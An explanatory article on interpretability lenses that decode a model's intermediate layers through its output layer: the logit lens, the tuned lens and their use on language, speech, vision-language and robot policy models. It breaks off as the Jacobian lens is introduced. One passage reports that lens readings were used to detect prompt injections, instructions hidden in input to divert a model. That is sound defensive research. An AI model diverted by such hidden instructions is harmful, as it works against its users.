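# The logit lens and the action lens: reading a model's intermediate layers through its output layer

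## Residual streams, output layers and robot policies

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a language model's intermediate layers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and turns the result of the last one into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that final step to the result of each intermediate layer, which gives a provisional prediction at that layer. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to robot policies, which are networks that output movements, and called it the "action lens". What each lens can show depends on how the network turns its last internal result into an output, which language models and robot policies do quite differently.

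### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary, which are mostly English words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. For example, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. This figure and the sizes below are for the version with 1,558 million parameters and come from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens.

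The model stores a vector of 1,600 numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Together, the embeddings form a matrix of about 80 million entries. The model first replaces each input token with its embedding and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Each position then has one vector of 1,600 numbers, which 48 layers modify in turn. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state of that position at that layer.

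A layer does not build the next hidden state from scratch. It computes a change and adds it to what is already there:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the learned part of layer $\ell$. It consists of attention, which brings in information from the hidden states at earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position alone. (The formula leaves out the other positions to stay short.) Over all 48 layers the additions accumulate:

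$$h_{48} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{47} f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

This running sum is usually called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, every intermediate hidden state has the same length as the final one, so any operation that accepts the final state will also accept the state after layer 12. The result may not be meaningful, though, because the 700th number in the vector might not play the same role after layer 12 as it does at the end.

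Because every layer adds something, the size of the entries varies from layer to layer and from position to position. Layer normalisation removes that variation. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the 1,600 entries from each of them, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$ entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

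GPT-2 normalises the input of each attention and feed-forward component in this way, and normalises once more after the last layer.

Next comes the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row of 1,600 numbers for each vocabulary item. Multiplying it by the normalised final state gives 50,257 scores, the logits:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{48})$$

Each logit is the dot product of the normalised state with one token's row in the output matrix, so a token scores high when the state points roughly in the direction of its row. GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix as the output matrix, while many other models learn a separate one.

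Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the predictions at two layers differ. For a probability distribution $Q$ and a reference distribution $P$, it is $\sum_i P_i \log (P_i/Q_i)$, which is zero when the two agree and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $P$ favours. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

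### Vision-language-action models

In robotics, a policy is a function that maps readings from the robot's cameras and joint sensors to the next command for its motors. Many recent policies start from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a vision-language-action (VLA) model as a policy made by fine-tuning such a network on large robot datasets for low-level control.

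Definitions of a vision-language-action (VLA) model differ. Reuss (2025), in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, quotes a survey that counts any system that takes images and an instruction and generates control commands. He also requires a backbone pretrained on large-scale vision-language data. His narrower definition is more useful here because a tool developed for language models is most likely to work in a network that began as one.

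*Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the template that nearly all VLA models follow. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred vectors, one per patch. These vectors and the embeddings of the instruction pass together through the backbone, the vision-language part of the model. In open models, the backbone typically has 2 to 7 billion parameters. An output module, often called the action head, then produces the robot's commands. So a VLA model has a residual stream, as GPT-2 does, but many of its positions represent image patches instead of pieces of text.

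A command for a robot arm is commonly seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one to open or close it. Most current policies predict several commands at once, called an action chunk. A chunk of eight commands for such an arm has 56 numbers. According to *Physical AI*, policies predict chunks because errors then have less opportunity to accumulate, the motion is smoother, and one pass through a large network provides several steps of control.

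Much of the evidence about the internals of these policies comes from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with a Franka Emika Panda arm. Kim and colleagues use its four best-known suites, each with ten tasks and 500 expert demonstrations. LIBERO-Spatial varies the scene layout, LIBERO-Object varies the objects, LIBERO-Goal varies the goal, and LIBERO-Long has tasks with many stages.

LIBERO is now almost too easy to be a useful test of skill. Reuss called it "basically solved" in October 2025, and added that it was designed to study lifelong learning, which almost nobody uses it for. It is also a weak test of whether a policy follows instructions. Jiang and colleagues measured success rates between 92.4% and 98.8% across the four suites for two current policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. When they replaced the instruction with an unrelated random sentence, π0.5 still completed 66.4% of the original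 tasks in LIBERO-Spatial, but only 11.7% in LIBERO-Goal. This suggests that in many scenes the image alone largely determines the movement. Success rates on LIBERO are therefore poor evidence of what a policy computes internally, though the benchmark is still a reasonable place to study that directly.

### Three forms of output

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* that VLA models differ mainly in the action head. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) sorts the common heads by interface into those that use action tokens, those that regress continuous values directly, and those that use flow matching, a form of iterative denoising.

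OpenVLA is the standard example of a policy that outputs tokens. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the model has 7 billion parameters, takes its language part from Llama 2 and learned from 970,000 robot episodes. Its developers reassigned some rarely used vocabulary items to stand for pieces of a robot command. The model therefore produces output as GPT-2 does, through the unembedding, logits and softmax described above, and it emits each command as seven tokens in a row. Kim and colleagues report that this takes 0.33 seconds per command on an NVIDIA A100 processor. A chunk of eight commands would take 56 passes through the decoder, which is far too slow for two-armed robots that need 25 to 50 commands a second.

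OpenVLA-OFT uses direct regression. It replaces the output embedding layer with a small feed-forward network that maps the final hidden states to continuous action values, and it decodes the whole chunk of actions in a single pass. Average success on the four LIBERO suites rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the policy generated actions 26 times as fast. These gains come from the whole recipe, not the regression head alone.

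This design has no logits or probabilities. The head gives one answer, even where the demonstrations contain several good ones. If half of them pass to the left of a bottle and half to the right, a compromise may hit the bottle. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *X-DiffVLA* that such heads tend to learn the mean of the possible actions. More precisely, *Physical AI* states that for the mean absolute error, the loss OpenVLA-OFT uses, the best single prediction is the median of each coordinate. It is less clear how much this harms performance in practice, since Kim and colleagues found that regression performed about as well as a diffusion head in their comparison.

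With iterative denoising, the policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it into a usable movement over several passes of a network, called denoising steps. A 2026 review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, gives 10 to 100 steps for diffusion and 10 for π0, an earlier flow-matching policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Because the starting noise differs between runs, the same scene can lead to the left-hand path in one run and the right-hand path in another.

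π0.5, the successor to π0, works this way. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the work of denoising to an action expert, a set of separate and smaller transformer weights that generates the chunk while attending to the backbone. The output of its last layer passes through a linear map to continuous values. These values are not yet the action. They describe the direction in which to move the current noisy chunk. π0.5 also keeps a text output, and before it moves the robot it predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". One policy can thus have an ordinary unembedding in one part and a quite different output in another.

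NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 is also a flow-matching policy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares it with π0.5. The action expert in π0.5 has 300 million parameters and shares attention with the backbone at every layer. GR00T N1.7's action module is a separate 32-layer transformer that receives input from the backbone only through dedicated cross-attention layers. Each module has its own residual stream, in addition to the backbone's.

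Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* explains that the loading software discards the top 12 of the backbone's 28 text layers and keeps 16. The backbone therefore outputs what was an intermediate hidden state in the original vision-language model, and the action module has learned to use it. If the original model's unembedding were applied to this output, it would receive a hidden state from a layer it was not trained to read.

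According to sources from 2026, denoising has become the usual choice. *Physical AI*, dated October, states that current generalist VLA models mostly take the continuous route and add a smaller action expert trained with flow matching or diffusion. *ActionCache* (2026) describes flow-based models as a prominent class, and Li and colleagues associate flow matching with currently popular models. Action tokens are still used, though. π0.5 learned from them in its first stage of training and acquired its action expert only in the second. Some policies in Reuss's overview combine the two approaches by applying denoising to discrete tokens, which lets them produce many tokens in parallel.

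OpenVLA's intermediate layers can be read with the same operations as a language model's. OpenVLA-OFT still has a head that maps one layer's hidden states to movements, but without probabilities. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, even the last layer of the action module gives only a correction to a noisy action chunk, and each denoising step produces a new set of hidden states. Training optimized the final output in all of these networks, so the intermediate layers could hold whatever helped produce it, and it is not obvious what can be read from them.

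## How the logit lens works

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final hidden state equals any earlier one plus the updates still to come. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use this fact to write the final logits as a function of the state $h_\ell$ after $\ell$ layers. For a model with 48 layers:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{47} f_k(h_k)\Big)$$

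The logit lens sets the sum of later updates to zero:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Softmax turns these logits into probabilities as usual. After the last layer, no updates are left to drop, so the lens returns the model's actual output. The method has no parameters of its own. In *Lenses*, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) contrast it with a trained probe, which needs a separate training run for each layer and a set of labels chosen in advance.

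A model continues a text using only its prediction at the last position, but the lens works at every position. Researchers usually show the results as a grid of layers against positions. According to *PatchLens* (2026), each cell conventionally gives the most probable token and one number, such as its probability or rank.

Some descriptions leave out the normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, writes the lens as $W_U h_\ell$. Dividing a state by its standard deviation changes how far apart the logits are, and so how confident the prediction looks. The learned scale and shift can also change which token comes first. Two published readings of the same layer may therefore differ only because one of them omits the normalisation.

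The result is the output the model would give if no later layer added anything. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this "pseudo-logits". The output is hypothetical because the model never stops at layer 12 and was never trained to make good predictions there.

The lens can also miss information that the layer contains. *PatchLens* points out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information they rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. For example, a hidden state could record that a quotation is still open, even though no single word represents that. Because the lens reads the hidden state without changing it, a reading doesn't prove that later layers use what it shows.

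### A worked example

Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalisation. Its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "the".

Suppose the state after some middle layer is (0.5, 1). Its dot products with the three rows are 0.5, 1 and −1.5. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.36 for "cat", 0.59 for "dog" and 0.05 for "the", so the lens reading is "dog".

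A later layer adds the update (2, 0), which moves the state to (2.5, 1). The logits become 2.5, 1 and −3.5. "Cat" now has a probability of 0.82, and the model outputs it.

The middle layer's reading correctly described the state at that layer but did not match the final answer. One common measure of the gap is the final answer's rank at the middle layer, where "cat" was second. Another is the KL divergence of the middle layer's distribution from the final one, which is 0.45 here (with natural logarithms).

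### Findings on GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to GPT-2 as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top guesses followed a rough progression through the layers. In the earliest layers they were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". They then became shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or register but the wrong word, and later improved. Some positions skipped a phase.

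The wrong guesses were often plausible. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" in the middle layers. GPT-2's final prediction was a comma, while the actual next word in the abstract is "billion". After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which was later replaced by the correct "oregressive".

The top guess doesn't show which other tokens ranked highly, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of the model's final choice at every layer. By the middle layers, that token was usually among the leading candidates, though not always first. A third set of plots showed the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, which fell fairly smoothly with depth apart from an abrupt drop at the first layer.

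Before the first layer, the lens mostly returns the input token, because GPT-2's embedding and output matrices are the same. Surprisingly, after just one layer, the distribution already resembles the final output more than the input. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 immediately converts its inputs into something close to a prediction instead of keeping them.

Another test made this hard to believe. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. To copy this rare word, the model must have stored it somewhere in a form that the lens did not show at that position.

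Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, then suggested plotting the divergence from the input too. KL divergence is not a distance, so a large drop in divergence from the output does not show how far the first layer has moved from the input. Nostalgebraist added the new plots to the post. In them, the first layer still produced a jump, but a much smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" stayed strikingly high. These results corrected the claim that the model discards its inputs immediately.

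nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later ones can copy them. The same plots give some reason for doubt, since "G" and "PT" were not well preserved in the abstract, although they were new there too. Another reader had a simpler account of the jump. The embedding can only support a prediction from one word, and the first layer brings in the whole preceding context, so a large change is what one would expect.

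A commenter noted that a paper on BERT, an earlier Google language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before.

nostalgebraist's evidence came from a handful of passages. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tested the progression on a larger scale, with Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and four models that included the same size of GPT-2. They used the tuned lens, a variant with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer and only 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses changed by the end. Function words and punctuation reached the top ranks earlier than nouns and verbs did.

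Gupta and colleagues describe the early readings as statistical guesses by the model. The readings could also be an effect of the lens, because a lens trained to match the final output will default to common words whenever the hidden state contains little it can use, whether or not the model is guessing. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens to address this concern.

They also ran an experiment whose outcome does not depend on a lens. They took a hidden state from a prompt that asked for "positive" or "negative" and copied it into the same layer of the same model while it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when the layer was early, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was late. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options in the top ranks. This is good evidence that, on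 such tasks, the lens readings reflect a real change in the computation.

### Why intermediate states are readable

During training, the unembedding receives only final states, so it is not obvious that it would produce anything sensible from the state after layer 20. nostalgebraist's post uses two premises to explain why it does.

The first reason is the model's residual connections, which was also the reply a reader got when asking why the entries of the vector should keep their meaning across layers. A layer that adds nothing leaves the state unchanged, so a feature stays in the same direction unless an update moves it. Layers should therefore tend to share a basis, meaning that a given direction in the vector keeps its role from one layer to the next.

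The second premise is that weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours spreading a change over many layers. A weight of 1 in a single layer has a penalty of 1, while ten layers with weights of 0.1 have a total penalty of 0.1. A model trained this way should approach its final state in many small steps.

If both premises hold, an intermediate state is a partly finished version of the final state in the same coordinates, and the unembedding will turn it into a partly finished prediction. Small steps should also make the change gradual, with early layers looking mostly like the input and late layers mostly like the output. But nostalgebraist found a larger jump at the first layer, even after the correction, so the argument accounts for the later layers better than for the first.

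nostalgebraist also described a model for which the lens would fail. Each of its layers rotates the hidden state before doing anything else, and the rest of the network takes the rotation into account, so its outputs are the same as GPT-2's. In the two-dimensional example, a 90-degree anticlockwise turn sends (0.5, 1) to (−1, 0.5). The logits are now −1 for "cat" and 0.5 for both other tokens. The lens reads a tie between "dog" and "the", at 0.45 each, where it previously read "dog". Turning the state back recovers (0.5, 1) exactly, so no information is lost. The lens fails only because the unembedding expects the original coordinates.

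Engineers have built models much like this one. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, applies an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) to the output of one component and undoes it in the next, which leaves the model's output unchanged. But such transformations require changes to the architecture. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) has to modify the skip connections, which carry the old state past each layer, to make the rotations work.

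Unmodified connections allow much less freedom. *ARO* (2026) explains that the computation stays exactly the same only if the embeddings, all the layers and the output head share one rotation. This holds for models with RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that does not subtract the mean. A shared rotation does not affect the lens, because it turns the rows of the unembedding together with the state and leaves their dot products unchanged.

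An ordinary transformer could still learn to rotate its state, but a layer would have to add the whole difference between the old state and the rotated one. In the example, that update is (−1.5, −0.5), which is about 1.4 times as long as the state. Weight decay makes such large rotations at every layer unlikely.

An update only 3.5% as long as the state can turn it by 2 degrees, and 45 such turns in the same direction add up to a right angle. The two premises therefore make neighbouring layers similar, but they don't guarantee that layer 3 and layer 48 share a basis. How well the lens works on a given model has to be tested. Belrose and colleagues measured a gradual drift between layers and found that the lens failed outright on some models.

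### Dividing a logit among components

The logit lens shows what has accumulated up to a given layer, and the same mathematics can show what each component contributed. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents this method, direct logit attribution, as an extension of the logit lens. It works because the final state is the sum of the components' outputs and the unembedding is linear, so the dot product of that sum with a token's unembedding row equals the sum of each output's dot product with the same row.

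In the example, the margin between "cat" and "dog" is the difference between their logits. The difference between their rows is (1, −1), so the middle-layer state (0.5, 1) contributes −0.5 to the margin and the later update (2, 0) contributes +2. The sum is 1.5, which is the difference between the final logits of 2.5 and 1.

Real models normalise the final state first. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for a model with RMSNorm and two candidate tokens $y$ and $y'$:

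$$z_y - z_{y'} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w\cdot e + \sum_i w\cdot a_i + \sum_\ell w\cdot m_\ell\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$. Each $a_i$ is the output of one attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention. The vector $w$ is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows, multiplied elementwise by the learned scale of the final normalisation. The divisor $\rho$ is the root mean square of the final state's entries.

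*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applies this to models that choose a label based on examples in the prompt. A few heads contribute much of the direct swing between labels, and many others contribute smaller amounts. In a Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of the swing and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3, 8 heads account for half and 45 account for 80%.

An attention head's contribution can be divided further, because the head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions. *Summing Up the Facts* uses this to split the contribution by the tokens it came from.

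A component's share of the margin can differ from the effect of removing it, because $\rho$ depends on every component. With root-mean-square normalisation in the example, $\rho$ is 1.90 and the update (2, 0) accounts for 1.05 of the margin. Removing that update would lower $\rho$ to 0.79 and the margin from 0.79 to −0.63, a change of 1.42. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes more generally that a non-linear final normalisation prevents a clean separation, and uses a linear approximation.

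Researchers usually hold the divisor fixed at its actual value. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the parts then add up to within 0.04 logits of the true margin of 4.31.

Direct attribution also misses indirect effects. A head may write nothing that favours "cat" and still provide the information that a later layer uses to write "cat". Direct attribution then assigns the whole effect to the later layer. To trace such a chain, researchers have to change the earlier component and observe the effects downstream.

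### Recent uses on speech and images

The lens can be useful wherever a network has an unembedding, even when the input is not text. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to PersonaPlex, a spoken-language model that listens and talks at the same time. While a user was speaking, the middle layers decoded to guesses about the user's next words. For example, after the user said "their" in a question about the pros and cons of renewable energy, the readings included "own" and "pro". While the model was speaking, the readings followed its own output.

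To measure this, Chang and colleagues tracked the probability that the lens assigned to the user's next audio token, averaged over 100 conversations. In the middle layers, it was high while the user spoke and dropped soon after the user stopped. In the final layers, it stayed low throughout, so reading only the last layer would have missed the effect. It stayed low there because these layers have to produce the model's own output at every step, even when that output is silence.

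When a user interrupted the model, the middle layers took 7 or 8 timesteps, about 0.6 seconds, to switch to predicting the user. Without an interruption, the switch was almost immediate. Chang and colleagues suspected that the model was missing the first words of interruptions, so they built a test around questions such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?", where the first word is essential.

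They then took the average difference between hidden states during listening and speaking, and added it to the model's state at the start of each interruption. Correct answers rose from 28% to 45%, and the share of responses that mentioned the first word rose from 40% to 72%. This intervention is stronger evidence than the readings alone because it shows that the difference between the listening and speaking states affects behaviour. It does not confirm that the model used each decoded word.

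In vision-language models, researchers apply the lens to the positions that represent image patches. If the lens gives "cat" a high probability at the patches showing a cat, the readings form a rough map of where the cat is. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the early layers give no useful reading of the patches showing a plate. From about halfway through the model, the top tokens name the object and its attributes: "plate", "white" and "round".

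Such maps are often poor. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, found that the maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B were sparse and confusing. They attribute this to attention, which mixes information from the image patches into the text positions, and to ordinary training, which does little to preserve each patch's own content. To fix this, they used the lens as a training objective, rewarding the model when patches inside an object's bounding box decode to the object's name and penalising it when patches outside do.

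They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on RefCOCO, a benchmark that requires finding the object a phrase describes. The overlap between the map and the true region rose from 65.1% to 71.2%. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 93.9%. The improvement in overlap is partly expected, since the training directly rewarded better maps. The POPE improvement is more informative because the model answers those questions in words. But it was measured on a retrained model and does not make the lens more reliable on the original one.

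In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested the logit lens on image patches across 15 vision-language models. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the top five descriptions of a patch fitted the image, and its judgments agreed substantially with human ones. Averaged over models and layers, the logit lens gave a fitting description for 24% of patches. Their own method, which compares each patch's hidden state with stored hidden states of words in real sentences, did so for 68%.

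The average combines very different results from lower and late layers. In the lower layers, the logit lens described fewer than 25% of patches in every model Krojer and colleagues trained for the comparison. In late layers, it described 60–80% in the models built on the language model OLMo. On images of written text, the lens tended to return a plausible next word instead of the word in the patch, such as "potato" where the patch contained "couch". This happened because the unembedding learned to predict what comes next, so a reading at an image patch can continue the content instead of describing it.

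## Why the logit lens misreads some models, and two corrections

The logit lens works well on GPT-2, but when nostalgebraist tried it in 2021 on GPT-Neo, a later family of open models, it found little useful information. Belrose and colleagues found more models on which the lens fails, measured the errors and traced them to properties of the hidden states. In 2023 they published a correction, the tuned lens. The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, starts from the same problem but is used to answer a different question.

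### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

nostalgebraist's own remedy for GPT-Neo was to run the intermediate state through the model's last layer before unembedding it. This worked only partly. Belrose and colleagues tried the extended lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B with the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Before layer 21, the readings made no sense.

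The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open models from 2022. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top guess was often the input token itself. At the word "best", for instance, it would return "best" instead of a word that could follow it. The lens can therefore show a provisional prediction on one model and merely repeat the input on another, so a researcher has to check which it is doing.

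Readings can also look sensible individually but be wrong on average. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues took the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary item and averaged it over a large sample of text. They did the same for the model's final output and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero, even if it often disagreed with the final output on particular words.

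On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A lens would score 4 bits if it gave every token a sixteenth of the average probability the model gives it, and gave the rest to tokens the model never predicts. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although Pythia 12B is 75 times as large.

Belrose and colleagues argue that, because of this bias, the changes from layer to layer should not be read as a model updating its beliefs as it processes evidence. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. If the lens gives "the" too low a probability at layer 10 on every text, an observer can predict the later rise without seeing the text, so the rise gives no information about any particular text.

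### Causes of the failures

Setting the later updates to zero would do little harm if they averaged zero over many texts, but training doesn't require them to. Suppose the later layer in the toy example from the previous section adds (2, 0) on every input. The unembedding then always receives states that include this addition, so a lens that omits it will underrate "cat" every time.

Another cause is that a few entries of the hidden state, called "rogue dimensions", vary far more than the rest and are spread unevenly across layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of them. One way they could distort a reading is through layer normalisation. If 1,599 entries are split almost evenly between 1 and −1 and one entry is 100, the standard deviation is about 2.7. Normalisation then shrinks the ordinary entries to about ±0.37, which reduces their contributions to the logits in proportion.

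The basis also drifts. Belrose and colleagues measured this with covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of entries varies together across tokens. They compared the matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers with a cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

The similarity is 1 when two layers' covariance matrices are proportional. With the two outlier dimensions removed from Pythia 12B, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which is especially bad for the logit lens because the unembedding is fitted to that layer's coordinates.

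Covariance is indirect evidence for a change of basis, since two layers could also hold different information in the same coordinates. Neighbouring layers seem largely compatible. Belrose and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia 6.9B and found that removing any layer except the first barely affected its predictions. Removing the first did serious damage, which agrees with the large first-layer jump that nostalgebraist saw on GPT-2.

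### The tuned lens

The tuned lens fixes these problems one at a time. It first replaces the missing updates with a learned constant $b_\ell$ instead of zero. In the toy example, the best constant is (2, 0), which moves the middle-layer state from (0.5, 1) to exactly the final state, (2.5, 1). Real updates vary from text to text, so a constant can supply only their average.

The second step is a learned matrix $A_\ell$ that maps the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the final layer:

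$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. Each layer has its own, while the model and its unembedding stay frozen.

A suitable matrix solves the rotation problem completely. In the rotated toy example, a clockwise turn of 90 degrees restores the original state:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

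With this matrix alone, the reading is "dog" at 0.59 again.

In a real model nobody knows the right matrix, so Belrose and colleagues train it. The loss is the KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the model's final distribution, averaged over many tokens. Every translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators can be trained in less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

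Training one model to match another's output is called distillation. A lens trained instead on the words that actually come next in the text could learn to make predictions that the model does not make. After "model with 175", for example, training on the text would reward the lens for predicting the true next word, "billion", even though GPT-2 predicted a comma. Distillation rewards the lens for the comma, which is correct because the lens is meant to show what GPT-2 predicts.

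The translator is also small. For the 1,600-dimensional GPT-2, each layer's translator matrix has 2.6 million entries, while a separate unembedding for that layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding took more data and often gave worse predictions.

### Results and transfer

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also predicted the next word better at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and it gave usable readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its results varied less between separately trained models.

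A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss was larger between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss). This supports the account of drift, because it links the covariance measurements to how well a translator works on other layers.

Translators also transfer from a base model to a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On general web text, the lens's divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. On assistant conversations, they found no significant difference.

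With the new lens, some earlier experiments could be extended to models where the logit lens had failed. When a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, intermediate layers can give better answers than the final output. Belrose and colleagues found this pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer.

They also used the sequence of readings to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to divert the model. On Pythia 12B, the tuned lens gave perfect or nearly perfect detection on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. These results support the tuned lens less than the scores suggest, because a simple measure of how unusual a single middle layer's hidden state is did at least as well on almost every task. On one task, that measure scored 1.00 and the tuned lens scored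 0.74.

Belrose and colleagues also used both lenses to test whether harder questions settle in later layers. With each lens, they found the layer at which Pythia 12B's top guess stopped changing, and compared it with the training step at which the model's answer to the same question had settled. With the tuned lens, answers that took longer to learn also tended to settle in later layers on all 11 tasks they report. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight tasks, and it was negative with the logit lens on two.

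### Causal tests of the tuned lens

A trained map can use features of the hidden state that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a method they call causal basis extraction. It searches for the direction whose erasure changes the lens reading most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. To erase a direction, they replace the state's component along it with the average over the dataset rather than with zero, which might be an unusual value that disturbs the network.

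They then erased the same directions in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model's output. The reverse did occur, since even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

A change to a hidden state can affect the lens reading and the model's output equally strongly but favor different words in each. A further test, stimulus-response alignment, therefore compares the direction of the two effects. Belrose and colleagues took the part of a hidden state that lies in the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced it with the same part from another text. They then computed a cosine similarity between the resulting log-probability changes in the lens reading (the stimulus)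 and in the model's output (the response). In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

### The objection to a trained map

The toy example also shows a flaw in the tuned lens, which can read out an answer that the network has not computed yet. Its loss is lowest when its reading equals the final output, so training adds the constant (2, 0) and the lens reads "cat" at the middle layer. But the state at that layer favours "dog", and "cat" wins only because of what the later layer adds.

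Belrose and colleagues answer the general worry about trained probes in two ways. Distillation does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned, and the causal tests show that the lens relies on features the model also uses. Neither point fully answers this more specific objection. The final output includes the work of all the later layers, so a lens can match it by predicting the results of that work. And a direction may matter to both the lens and the model because it holds information that a later layer will use to compute the answer.

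Anticipation is useful to someone who wants to know early what the model will output, but it is an error if the goal is to learn what layer 12 contains.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a lens meant for the second purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This lens also applies a matrix before the unembedding, but the matrix is computed from derivatives instead of trained.

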